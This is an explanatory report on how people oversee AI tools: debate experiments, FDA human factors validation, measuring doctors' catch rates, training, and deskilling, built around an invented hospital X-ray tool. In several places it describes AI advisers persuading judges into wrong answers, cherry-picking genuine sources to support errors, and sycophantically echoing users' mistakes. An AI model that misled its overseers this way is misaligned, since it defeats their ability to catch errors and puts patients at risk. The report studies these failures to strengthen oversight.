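The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. The answer is wrong half the time.

Early results on debate depended on what the debaters could see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount that short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about long texts. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped human judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. In some of these experiments, the debaters could cite verified quotations from the text. In another 2024 study, with AI models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage over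 answering directly unless the debaters had information hidden from the judges.

Two newer experiments tested debate on people who had their own beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Carro and colleagues used statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as imaging black holes.

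| Experiment | Aid | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |

Rahman and colleagues also show how persuasive a single adviser can be. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched in 51% when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate protected correct beliefs better. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 9% of debates and 23% of single-adviser sessions. Among sceptical judges, the advantage of debate was small and could have been chance.

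The improvement Carro and colleagues found in the debate group is less impressive than it looks. The group's 92 judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve, and their final score was not clearly better than guessing. Their lead over the 80 people who had a single adviser could also be due to chance. The single adviser did raise people's confidence from 57% to 73%, but without making them more accurate.

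Carro and colleagues got better results when they grouped judges in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, with 65% of the groups' decisions correct. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but no more accurate, which is another reason to collect several readers' answers separately.

Neither experiment shows that debate is better than accepting the answers of a good system. Accepting every answer works badly when the adviser is wrong half the time, but a useful tool is wrong much less often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with a leading model that gave its best answer.

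### When an aid is checkable and when it only persuades

The best evidence on why aids differ comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study in which people and an AI rated the accuracy of sentences. For the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work.

One group saw only the AI's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages. When the AI's verdict was right, these people were correct 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64% of the time, compared with 62%, so the quotations did no measurable harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people a single round of opposing arguments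 made no significant difference in either case.

In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more skilled, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

A novice can check what an aid gives her if she can confirm it without trusting the AI or having the skill she lacks. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people asked the model for a quotation from the story and then looked for it in the text. A critique of a program might include an input that makes the program crash, which anyone able to run the program can try.

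GPT-4's research guidance on a Lojban translation contained both kinds of help. It suggested looking up two particular words, which takes only a dictionary. It also suggested considering whether nuances or idioms might affect the translation, which someone who does not know the language cannot judge.

When a novice cannot test an AI's reasoning, seeing it mostly gives her more grounds to agree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

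An AI can also support a wrong answer with genuine sources by selecting the ones that favor it. The advisers in the COVID-19 experiment cited references and still talked people out of half of their correct answers. An overseer therefore needs to see the best evidence for and against an answer. She also needs to know what would contradict the answer, or she may treat an unsuccessful search for contradictions as confirmation.

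Another approach is to break a hard question into parts that a person can check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an AI divided questions into smaller ones, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the answers. On questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised accuracy by 10 points for facts that people could look up, 25 for questions about long stories and 18 for very difficult exam questions. It did not improve accuracy on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was lying. If so, a novice can check every part correctly and still miss the problem.

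### What to ask of a novice

Novices working alone will know the answer to only some of the questions that a stronger system gets wrong. In the same study, the AI was wrong on 31% of questions, and the majority of people who answered without help were right on fewer than a third of those. An organisation should therefore not rely on a novice's approval to catch the system's errors unless the novice can check something that would reveal them.

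Suppose the hospital's tool reports the finding, and one model argues that the shadow is real while another argues it is a rib. The junior doctor can't settle this by looking at the image, so she may side with whichever model writes better. But if the second model cites a March report that describes the same shadow as an old scar, she can open the report. She can also check that the X-ray belongs to the right patient and that the tool read the latest image.

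The hospital could give her those checks and ask a consultant what the shadow is. Her record should then state what she checked, because a plain "confirmed" would suggest that two readers had agreed about the shadow. If no consultant could judge it either, the hospital would have to limit what staff may do based on the tool's result alone, for example by requiring another type of scan before a risky treatment.

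This division of work may no longer work if the tool is upgraded. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, including debate, in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A more accurate tool would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be mistakes that neither the junior doctor nor the consultant could catch.

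## Testing the design on the people who will use it

The invented hospital has based all its choices so far on guesses about its doctors. It expects juniors to press "not sure" when a shadow puzzles them, and consultants to open the full image before they confirm a result. These expectations could be wrong, as Boeing's were about its pilots. The hospital can check them with *human factors validation*, which medical device makers use. In this test, representative users carry out realistic critical tasks with the finished design.

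The FDA set out the procedure in its 2016 guidance. The human factors firm Research Collective explains that the FDA revised this guidance on 3 August 2026, mainly to update definitions and remove a sample report. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core expectations for validation testing stayed the same.

### Setting up the test

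The FDA wants at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. The hospital's consultants and juniors are likely to make different errors, so it needs 15 of each, and another 15 if it treats untrained locums as a third group. Each group should cover the range of people in it, from a junior in her first week to one who has used the tool for six months. Manufacturers should almost never test their own employees, and the hospital should likewise leave out the doctors who helped design the arrangement, because they already know what the screen is meant to show.

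Participants perform every critical task, in the order it would come up in normal work. A session in the hospital might include a wrong result, an image the tool failed to read and a correction that has to reach the ward. The tool may fail to read an image only once a month, but the FDA wants the test to include rare situations if an error in them could cause serious harm.

The testers decide beforehand what counts as success on each task. If the design requires juniors to escalate doubtful images, a junior who escalates a wrong result has succeeded, even though she has not corrected it.

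The test conditions should be realistic enough for the results to apply to real use. The FDA mentions dim lighting, several alarms at once, distractions and competing tasks. The junior doctors should therefore work on a ward monitor in a noisy room with a ringing phone. The consultants need a long list of X-rays, because the hospital predicts in its risk table that they will grow careless after seeing many correct results.

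Participants get no help, and nobody tells them to read the instructions, which are available only if real users would have them. The FDA also rules out asking people to think aloud, since they don't do that in ordinary use. Thinking aloud is a further problem when testing overseers, because a doctor who has to explain why she accepts each result may look harder at the image than she would on a shift at four in the morning.

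Participants should get the same training as real users, or none if most users will get none. The FDA regards a test as invalid if it trains people differently. Because people forget, some time should pass between training and test. An hour is enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. The hospital's juniors would take their 20-minute online module and come back for the test a few days later. Its consultants had their half-day course a year ago, so they should sit the test without a refresher.

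### Watching first and asking afterwards

Observers record what participants do, including repeated attempts, signs of confusion, and close calls, in which someone makes an error but recovers before it can cause harm.

Testers can't always tell what a user understands by watching her, so they also ask open, neutral questions. For example, if a tool checks for only one finding, they could ask a junior doctor, "What can you conclude about the patient's chest from this result?" Her answer would show whether she thinks "no finding" means a normal chest. They wouldn't ask, "Did you know that the tool checks for only one finding?" because that would give her the answer.

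The interview can't replace observation. The FDA points out that a participant may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. A doctor who has accepted a wrong result usually won't have noticed the error. The interview comes after all the scenarios because asking the doctor about an error straight away would put her on her guard for the remaining images.

Testers use the interview to find the cause of each error. In a hypothetical case from the FDA's guidance, three participants started to flush an infusion line while it was still attached to the patient. Observers could not tell why, but the participants then explained that the options on the screen had confused them. Two others who had done the task correctly said the same. The manufacturer redesigned the screen and tested it again, and nobody repeated the error.

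Two junior doctors in the hospital might confirm the same wrong result for unrelated reasons, and the two errors need different controls. One might have answered the phone and never opened the image, while the other studied the image and mistook the shadow for a rib.

The test itself can also cause errors. One of the FDA's examples is a participant who doesn't check an expiry date because she doesn't expect test supplies to have expired. A doctor might likewise assume somebody had already checked the test images. The FDA accepts such explanations, but if there are many, the test was probably too artificial and the manufacturer may have to repeat it.

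### Why a promise of more training is not enough

A validation test should find no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or reduce. If it finds one, the FDA does not accept a manufacturer's offer to add training or rewrite the instructions without new data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level. It also rejects a promise to fix the fault in a later version.

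Training is the usual response when staff make mistakes, but the participants who failed had already received the training that real users will get. A longer course is a new and untested control, and its effect may fade before a doctor needs it. If the hospital wants to replace the juniors' online module with a half-day course, it should give the course to a new group of juniors, wait, and then test them on images they have not seen. The hospital can limit the retest to the parts of the work that the change affects.

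Some errors will remain after any redesign. In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but said "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk, since further changes to the meter would probably not reduce it and the meter's benefits outweigh it.

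Missed shadows are partly of this kind. Even excellent consultants overlook some, so the hospital can't demand a test with no misses. It needs a number to decide whether the remaining misses are few enough to tolerate.

### Where the figure of 15 comes from

The FDA bases its minimum on an experiment by Faulkner, *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). She had 60 people with varying computer experience use a piece of software and recorded the problems they ran into. She then examined 100 samples of each size to see what share of the known problems a smaller test would have found. These are her results as the FDA gives them:

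| People in the sample | Problems found, average | Problems found, worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Beyond 15 people, each extra participant adds little. With five, a manufacturer might be unlucky and miss almost half of the problems.

The figures are for one piece of software, and the FDA does not present them as a general rule. It explains that some people are more likely than others to encounter a problem, and that subtle problems and highly skilled users both require larger samples. Among 15 people, a fault that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 14% for a fault that affects one in a hundred. Testing with 15 consultants may therefore reveal fewer of the design's faults than testing with 15 juniors, because consultants encounter problems less often.

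The FDA calls validation "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Validation is meant to find the part of the design that causes an error. The FDA says it is not meant to measure how often the error happens or to compare results with a numerical pass mark. A hospital that reports "14 of our 15 doctors passed" as a 93% catch rate is using the test to measure something it was not designed to measure.

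### What it takes to measure a catch rate

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI covers measurement separately, under performance validation. For software that helps doctors read medical images, the usual method is a *reader study*, which compares how well the intended users do with and without the software. The hospital should also measure the error rate of the tool alone, because the break-even test requires it.

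To measure how often doctors catch the tool's errors, the hospital needs to show them X-rays that the tool is known to have misread. The surer the hospital wants to be of the result, the more doctors and images it needs.

The easiest case is a task that almost everyone should get right, such as noticing that the tool has not read an image. Suppose 15 doctors try it once each and nobody misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)<sup>15</sup>, which is about 5% when m is 18%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 18%, or nearly one doctor in five.

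| Doctors tested once each | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

To show a miss rate below 5%, the hospital needs to test 59 doctors with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

Wrong readings are harder to catch, so the hospital has to estimate a catch rate somewhere between the extremes of 0% and 100%. If each of 15 junior doctors sees one seeded error and four catch it, the estimate is 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 55%. The hospital can't tell from that result whether the juniors are nearly useless as overseers or almost as good as the consultants.

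Showing each junior ten seeded errors gives 150 decisions, but these aren't independent, because a doctor who misses one faint shadow is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (d − 1) × r, where d is the number of decisions per doctor and r is the correlation between decisions by the same doctor. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 150 decisions are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. A catch rate of 25% would then have an interval of roughly 13% to 37%, compared with about 18% to 32% if all 150 decisions were independent. In its draft, the FDA asks for a similar allowance when a study includes several observations of the same patient.

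Adding doctors therefore helps more than adding images per doctor. If all 15 juniors read the same ten images, the result also depends on which ten the hospital chose.

Measuring the false override rate takes even more decisions, because the rate is small and the break-even test is sensitive to it. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of X-rays and a consultant catches 60% of those errors. She improves on the tool only if she wrongly rejects fewer than about 3.2% of its correct results. If the consultants together rejected 14 of 700 correct results, or 2%, the hospital could barely conclude with 95% confidence that their true rate was below that limit. Even that conclusion assumes that the 60% is exact and the decisions are independent.

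Each of the 15 consultants would need to review about 47 correctly read X-rays plus the ten seeded errors. At four minutes an image, this would take almost four hours.

In its draft, the FDA expects manufacturers to set their success criteria before a study begins and to judge the result by its confidence interval, because the estimate alone doesn't show the uncertainty. A hospital that chose its pass mark after seeing the scores could easily justify one low enough to pass.

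### Reporting each group separately

A hospital short of volunteers might combine its two groups of doctors. Suppose 15 juniors catch 25% of the seeded errors and 15 consultants catch 60%. The combined catch rate is 42.5%, which describes neither group. If the pass mark were 40%, the design would pass, and the hospital would staff its nights with juniors who miss 75% of the errors.

The average also depends on which doctors take part. With 25 consultants and five juniors, it would be 54%, even though no doctor had improved.

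Combining the groups can also be unfair to the experts. At the rates assumed earlier, the consultants override 2% of correct results and the juniors 8%, an average of 5%. The combined doctors would then be 8.5 times as likely to reject a wrong result as a correct one. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, they need a ratio of 19, so the hospital would conclude that nobody should overrule it, even though the consultants' own ratio of 30 is high enough.

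The FDA gives similar advice in its 2025 draft. It warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others, and asks manufacturers to plan their subgroup analyses in advance. Most of the subgroups it lists concern patients, sites and equipment, but it also lists the user's skill level "when relevant", which it plainly is when specialists and novices share an oversight design.

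This advice is still provisional. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026 and had not finished it by October 2026, when Taylor reported on the priorities for fiscal 2027.

Separate analysis works only if each group is large enough by itself. In a test with one seeded error per doctor, nine of 15 consultants and four of 15 juniors might catch theirs. A gap at least that wide would arise about 14% of the time even if the groups were equally good. The hospital would need more doctors or more errors per doctor before it could rely on the comparison.

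### Choosing the seeded errors

The catch rate depends on which errors the hospital plants. Suppose doctors catch 60% of the tool's obvious errors and 10% of its subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 35%. If four out of five of the tool's real errors are subtle, doctors on the ward will catch only 20% of its errors. The hospital should therefore find out what kinds of error its tool makes, and either plant them in the same proportions or weight the results to match. It should report missed findings and false alarms separately.

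Real errors make a better test than invented ones. The simplest source is the log of results that doctors have corrected, but it contains only errors that somebody caught, so a test built from it would overestimate how well doctors catch errors. A better source is patients whose later scans or treatment showed that the first reading was wrong, whether or not anyone noticed at the time.

The people who establish the right answer should not see the tool's result while doing so, because it may sway them too. The FDA's draft asks for this, and also asks that the study's readers not know the right answers.

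Leaving out blurred or disputed images can make a tool look more accurate than it is. The FDA's draft illustrates this with two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to diagnose a skin disease. One app rejects more photographs as poor in quality and appears more accurate, perhaps only because many of the photographs it rejects are difficult cases. If the hospital left out such images from the portable X-ray machine, it would remove the ones on which its tool most often fails.

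### Rare errors and doctors who know they are being tested

At a 5% error rate, a doctor has to read about 200 X-rays to see ten errors. That takes a consultant two full days and a junior 13 nights. Including more errors shortens the test but changes how people behave. In the session described above, with ten errors among 57 images, about one result in six is wrong. Doctors who notice this may catch more errors than they would on the ward, but also reject more correct results.

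One compromise is to begin the session with a long run of correct results and report the catch rate for the first seeded error separately from the rate for the rest. If the doctors catch far fewer first errors than later ones, the overall rate probably overstates how well they catch errors. But each doctor has only one first error, so a precise estimate again requires many doctors. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which each tester saw only one, needed more than a thousand testers.

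Knowing about the test may also make doctors more careful, while the lack of real consequences may make them less so. The hospital can't remove either effect or assume that they cancel out. It can tell the doctors truthfully that it is testing a new way of working, without revealing how many of the results are wrong. In the interview, it can ask whether they would have done the same on a real shift.

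The FDA recommends testing in actual use when a simulation can't reproduce the conditions well enough, and only after simulated tests have shown the design to be reasonably safe. Clinical studies may be no closer to ordinary use than simulations are, because their participants generally receive different training from real users and work under closer supervision. Hospitals can also deliberately introduce errors during normal shifts, as long as they prevent those errors from reaching patients.

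### When manufacturers must send in their results

FDA guidance partly determines whether the regulator has already seen a test of an AI tool on people like the doctors at the hospital that buys it. The guidance, which the FDA issued on 29 May 2026 and began to apply on 1 August, covers what human factors information manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device. It is not binding, according to the official notice, the Federal Register's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026).

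FDA staff explained the decision process at a public briefing in July, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026):

1. The manufacturer asks whether it is modifying an existing device. A new device can count as a modification if its interface resembles one that the manufacturer already sells and it relies on the earlier device's human factors information.
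2. If so, it asks whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. If nothing on that list changes, a conclusion and a short summary are enough.
3. Otherwise, and for all other new devices, it asks whether there are critical tasks or, for a modified device, whether the change adds or affects any. If not, it explains why.
4. If there are, it considers how people have used such an interface before, how complex the interface is and how well existing controls work. It then either submits a full report with validation results or explains why it need not.

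The last step is new. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the 2022 draft, a critical task led straight to a full report. In the FDA's examples, the maker of a new single-use lancet can leave out validation results because the device is simple and familiar, even though it involves critical tasks. The maker of an implanted drug pump who replaces its monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen has to include them, because the interface is complex and has a history of errors.

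Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, welcomes the flexibility and says that her consultancy had already used such justifications successfully many times. Lenz is more cautious. In her experience, FDA reviewers expect results from human factors studies, and she advises companies to have them ready even when the guidance seems not to require them.

It is unclear whether the hospital's X-ray tool would count as complex. Lenz quotes the guidance as describing complex interfaces in terms of programming, monitoring, maintenance and many steps. A screen that displays "finding" or "no finding" involves little of that, so a manufacturer could argue that it is simple, even though deciding whether to believe the result is difficult. At the briefing, the FDA's Anthony Maiorana acknowledged that AI keeps changing what "complex" means and that the agency had therefore not fixed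 a definition.

Software updates raise a similar problem. One of the FDA's examples is a program that detects abnormalities in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, it only has to submit the short summary. But such an update can make an overseer's knowledge of the system outdated and raise the ratio she needs for her overrides to help.

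The FDA stresses that these categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not how it should design its tests, so a manufacturer may have run a test even if it submitted no report. The hospital should ask for any results and check whether the participants included people like its junior doctors. After any update that changes where the tool goes wrong, it should also measure again how often its own doctors catch the tool's errors.

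## Training overseers and checking them in operation

A validation test shows only how the doctors perform on the day they take it. Six months later, the invented hospital may have new juniors, an updated X-ray tool and consultants who have seen thousands more correct results. The hospital has to train its overseers and then keep checking that they can still do the job.

### What training can repair

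Whether training helps depends on why an overseer fails. If a junior doctor confirms a wrong "no finding" result because she didn't know that the AI tool does poorly on portable X-rays, a minute's explanation can fill that gap. If she was in a hurry and never opened the image, a course would do little to help, and the hospital should first look at her workload and how her screen is set up. If she studied the image and misread it, she needs long practice in reading X-rays, and should escalate such cases until she has it.

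The hospital could choose between three kinds of training. It could give overseers a course in AI literacy (a term also used in the EU's AI Act), which would teach them how AI systems work in general and how they go wrong. It could warn them about automation bias. Or it could have them practice on cases that its own tool has misread.

### Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put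 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The error-free group listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. These figures include the three cases on which both groups received error-free recommendations. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they occurred, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on those cases was about 28 points.

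Participants could choose whether to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors may therefore have lowered the performance of those who read them by more than the averages show.

The course did not make the physicians in this trial immune to wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped them resist it because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 physicians it recruited were trained.

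### Courses, warnings and practice on failures

Two experiments outside medicine compared people with and without AI literacy training. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in survival scenarios with an AI assistant's help. A literacy lesson made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final rankings, which depended on how well they had ranked the items before consulting the assistant. The assistant also tended to give worse advice when it repeated more of the user's mistakes, a problem that a lesson for users can only partly address.

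In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. Participants scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on its questions about recognising when AI is persuading them. An organisation that looked only at the overall score would have judged the course a success. Neither experiment involved people overseeing AI in their own jobs, so a course designed for a particular job might do better.

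A warning about automation bias is easy to give, but it may only make people more suspicious of every result. With the rates invented for the hospital's junior doctor, the signal detection model predicts that a warning that raised her catch rate from 25% to 40% would also double her false override rate from 8% to 16%. On 2,000 X-rays, she would correct 15 more errors but wrongly override 152 more correct results. If she could escalate results but not override them, the consultant would receive 344 images instead of 177. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that training aimed only at mental shortcuts has had inconsistent results in medicine, where gaps in knowledge cause diagnostic errors about as often as mental shortcuts do.

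Practice on failures is more likely to help an overseer tell right results from wrong ones, because it teaches how the system behaves. The hospital could give each junior 20 X-rays that the tool misread, mixed with at least 20 that it read correctly, and reveal the answer after each decision. Someone who practises only on errors may learn to reject everything. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

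The evidence for such practice is mostly indirect, such as the link Berger and colleagues found between feedback and better joint results. The hospital could run its own comparison by giving half of its new juniors the online module and the other half the module plus practice, then testing both groups on new images some weeks later. With 15 doctors in each group and ten seeded errors per doctor, the comparison could detect only a large benefit. Under the same assumptions as in the validation test, a difference in catch rates of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

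### Experts who lose practice

Even a well-trained overseer may get worse once an AI system does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

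In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

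The AI system may have looked beneficial to anyone who started measuring only after it was introduced. After that, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI, which was 3 percentage points more than without it but 3 points less than before they had used it. The difference between the original rate and the rate with AI could be due to chance. Even so, a hospital needs to measure how well its doctors read X-rays before it introduces a tool, because it cannot measure that baseline later.

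The study was observational, and the fall has several other possible explanations. The patients differed between the two periods, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they find.

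Workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

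The results on the most dangerous growths are also more reassuring. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

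Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

Years without practice may cause a more lasting loss of skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

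A change of habit among the hospital's consultants would matter most when the tool goes offline and they have to take over, but a real loss of skill would also weaken their daily checking, because their ability to catch the tool's errors comes largely from being able to read X-rays without it. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes the same case by comparison with pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The hospital could start with one session a month on old X-rays, so no current patient would go without the tool.

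### Novices who never learn

Junior doctors have less skill to lose, but relying on AI may keep them from acquiring it. In January 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was unfamiliar to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Scientific American. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill an overseer of a coding agent needs.

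*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, notes that engineers who used the AI assistant were not significantly faster. Those who used it to understand the work tended to retain what they learned, while those who delegated the work to it tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have both asked better questions and learned more. The experiment also covered only one task and a quiz soon afterwards, so it does not show how skills change over a year on the job.

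Other studies suggest that AI can help or hinder learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session did better on a test than students without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. When the researchers excluded students who had broken the rules, the benefit was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified the rule-breakers.

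The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's immediate results but made their later unaided work worse. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who did not ask. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but the study also found that people did worse alone than their results with AI suggested.

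The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial fit that description. They found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using the AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% after it was withdrawn. Adjusting for differences between the doctors removed almost all of the gain that remained after withdrawal. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

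The invented hospital should therefore not expect its juniors to get better at reading X-rays just by confirming 15 of the tool's results each night shift. A junior gets practice at reading X-rays if she records her own reading first and later learns what the consultant decided. Every referral can give her this practice, provided that the consultant's answer reaches her as well as the ward.

### Why a low override rate proves little

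Hospitals can easily count how often doctors overrule an AI tool, and a very low figure may look like a sign of inattention. It could also mean that the tool is good. The override rate combines the catch rate c, the false override rate f and the tool's error rate e:

override rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose the invented consultant overrides about 50 of 2,000 results, or 2.5%. The hospital could not tell from that rate alone whether she is attentive or how accurate the tool is. If she is attentive and the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, she might catch 60% of its errors and reject 2% of its correct results. She would then override 52 results and miss eight errors. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and she looks properly at only half of the images, her catch rate falls to 30% and her false override rate to 1%. She would override 49 results and miss 70 errors.

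A higher override rate is not necessarily better either. In the earlier example, the junior doctor overrode 177 results and the consultant 98, and the junior's overrides did harm. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of trials, participants caught about 39% of its errors and rejected about 28% of its correct answers. Changing how the AI presented its advice changed how often participants followed it but did not detectably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

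*Augmentation or erosion?* lists further reasons for a low override rate, including easy cases and a workflow that gives doctors no real chance to disagree. A high rate may occur because doctors are tired of alerts. The review recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audit and never using them alone to measure performance. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

### A monitoring routine

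To explain its override rate, the hospital needs to measure the parts of that rate separately. No single check does this, so the hospital could combine several.

**Seeded errors** measure the catch rate. The hospital could add two old X-rays a day to the consultants' list, each with a wrong result from the tool. Once the consultant has decided, the software would remove the X-ray and reveal the answer. Two seeded errors among 100 X-rays would not change the job much. This method would fail at night, because a junior who has just examined her patients will notice an X-ray of someone she has never met. A few test images at the start of a shift would be less realistic but safe.

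**Blind re-review** measures how often the tool and the doctors are wrong on real patients. A consultant re-reads a sample of past X-rays without seeing the tool's result or the first doctor's decision. The sample has to include results that doctors accepted, because the errors they missed are among them. It also has to be large, because wrong acceptances are rare. Even in the example where the consultant looks properly at only half of the images, fewer than four of every 100 results she accepts are wrong, and re-reading 100 X-rays at four minutes each takes nearly seven hours. The second reader will make mistakes too, so a third should settle disagreements, using any later scans.

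The software logs **time per case** automatically. The clearest warning is a result that someone confirmed without opening the image. A fall in the average time is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have become careless or just quicker. If doctors know that the hospital judges them on this measure, some will leave images open while they do something else.

Having doctors read X-rays without AI shows whether they are losing or gaining skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The hospital could use the monthly sessions on old X-rays to measure performance without AI, then compare it with the baseline from before the tool arrived.

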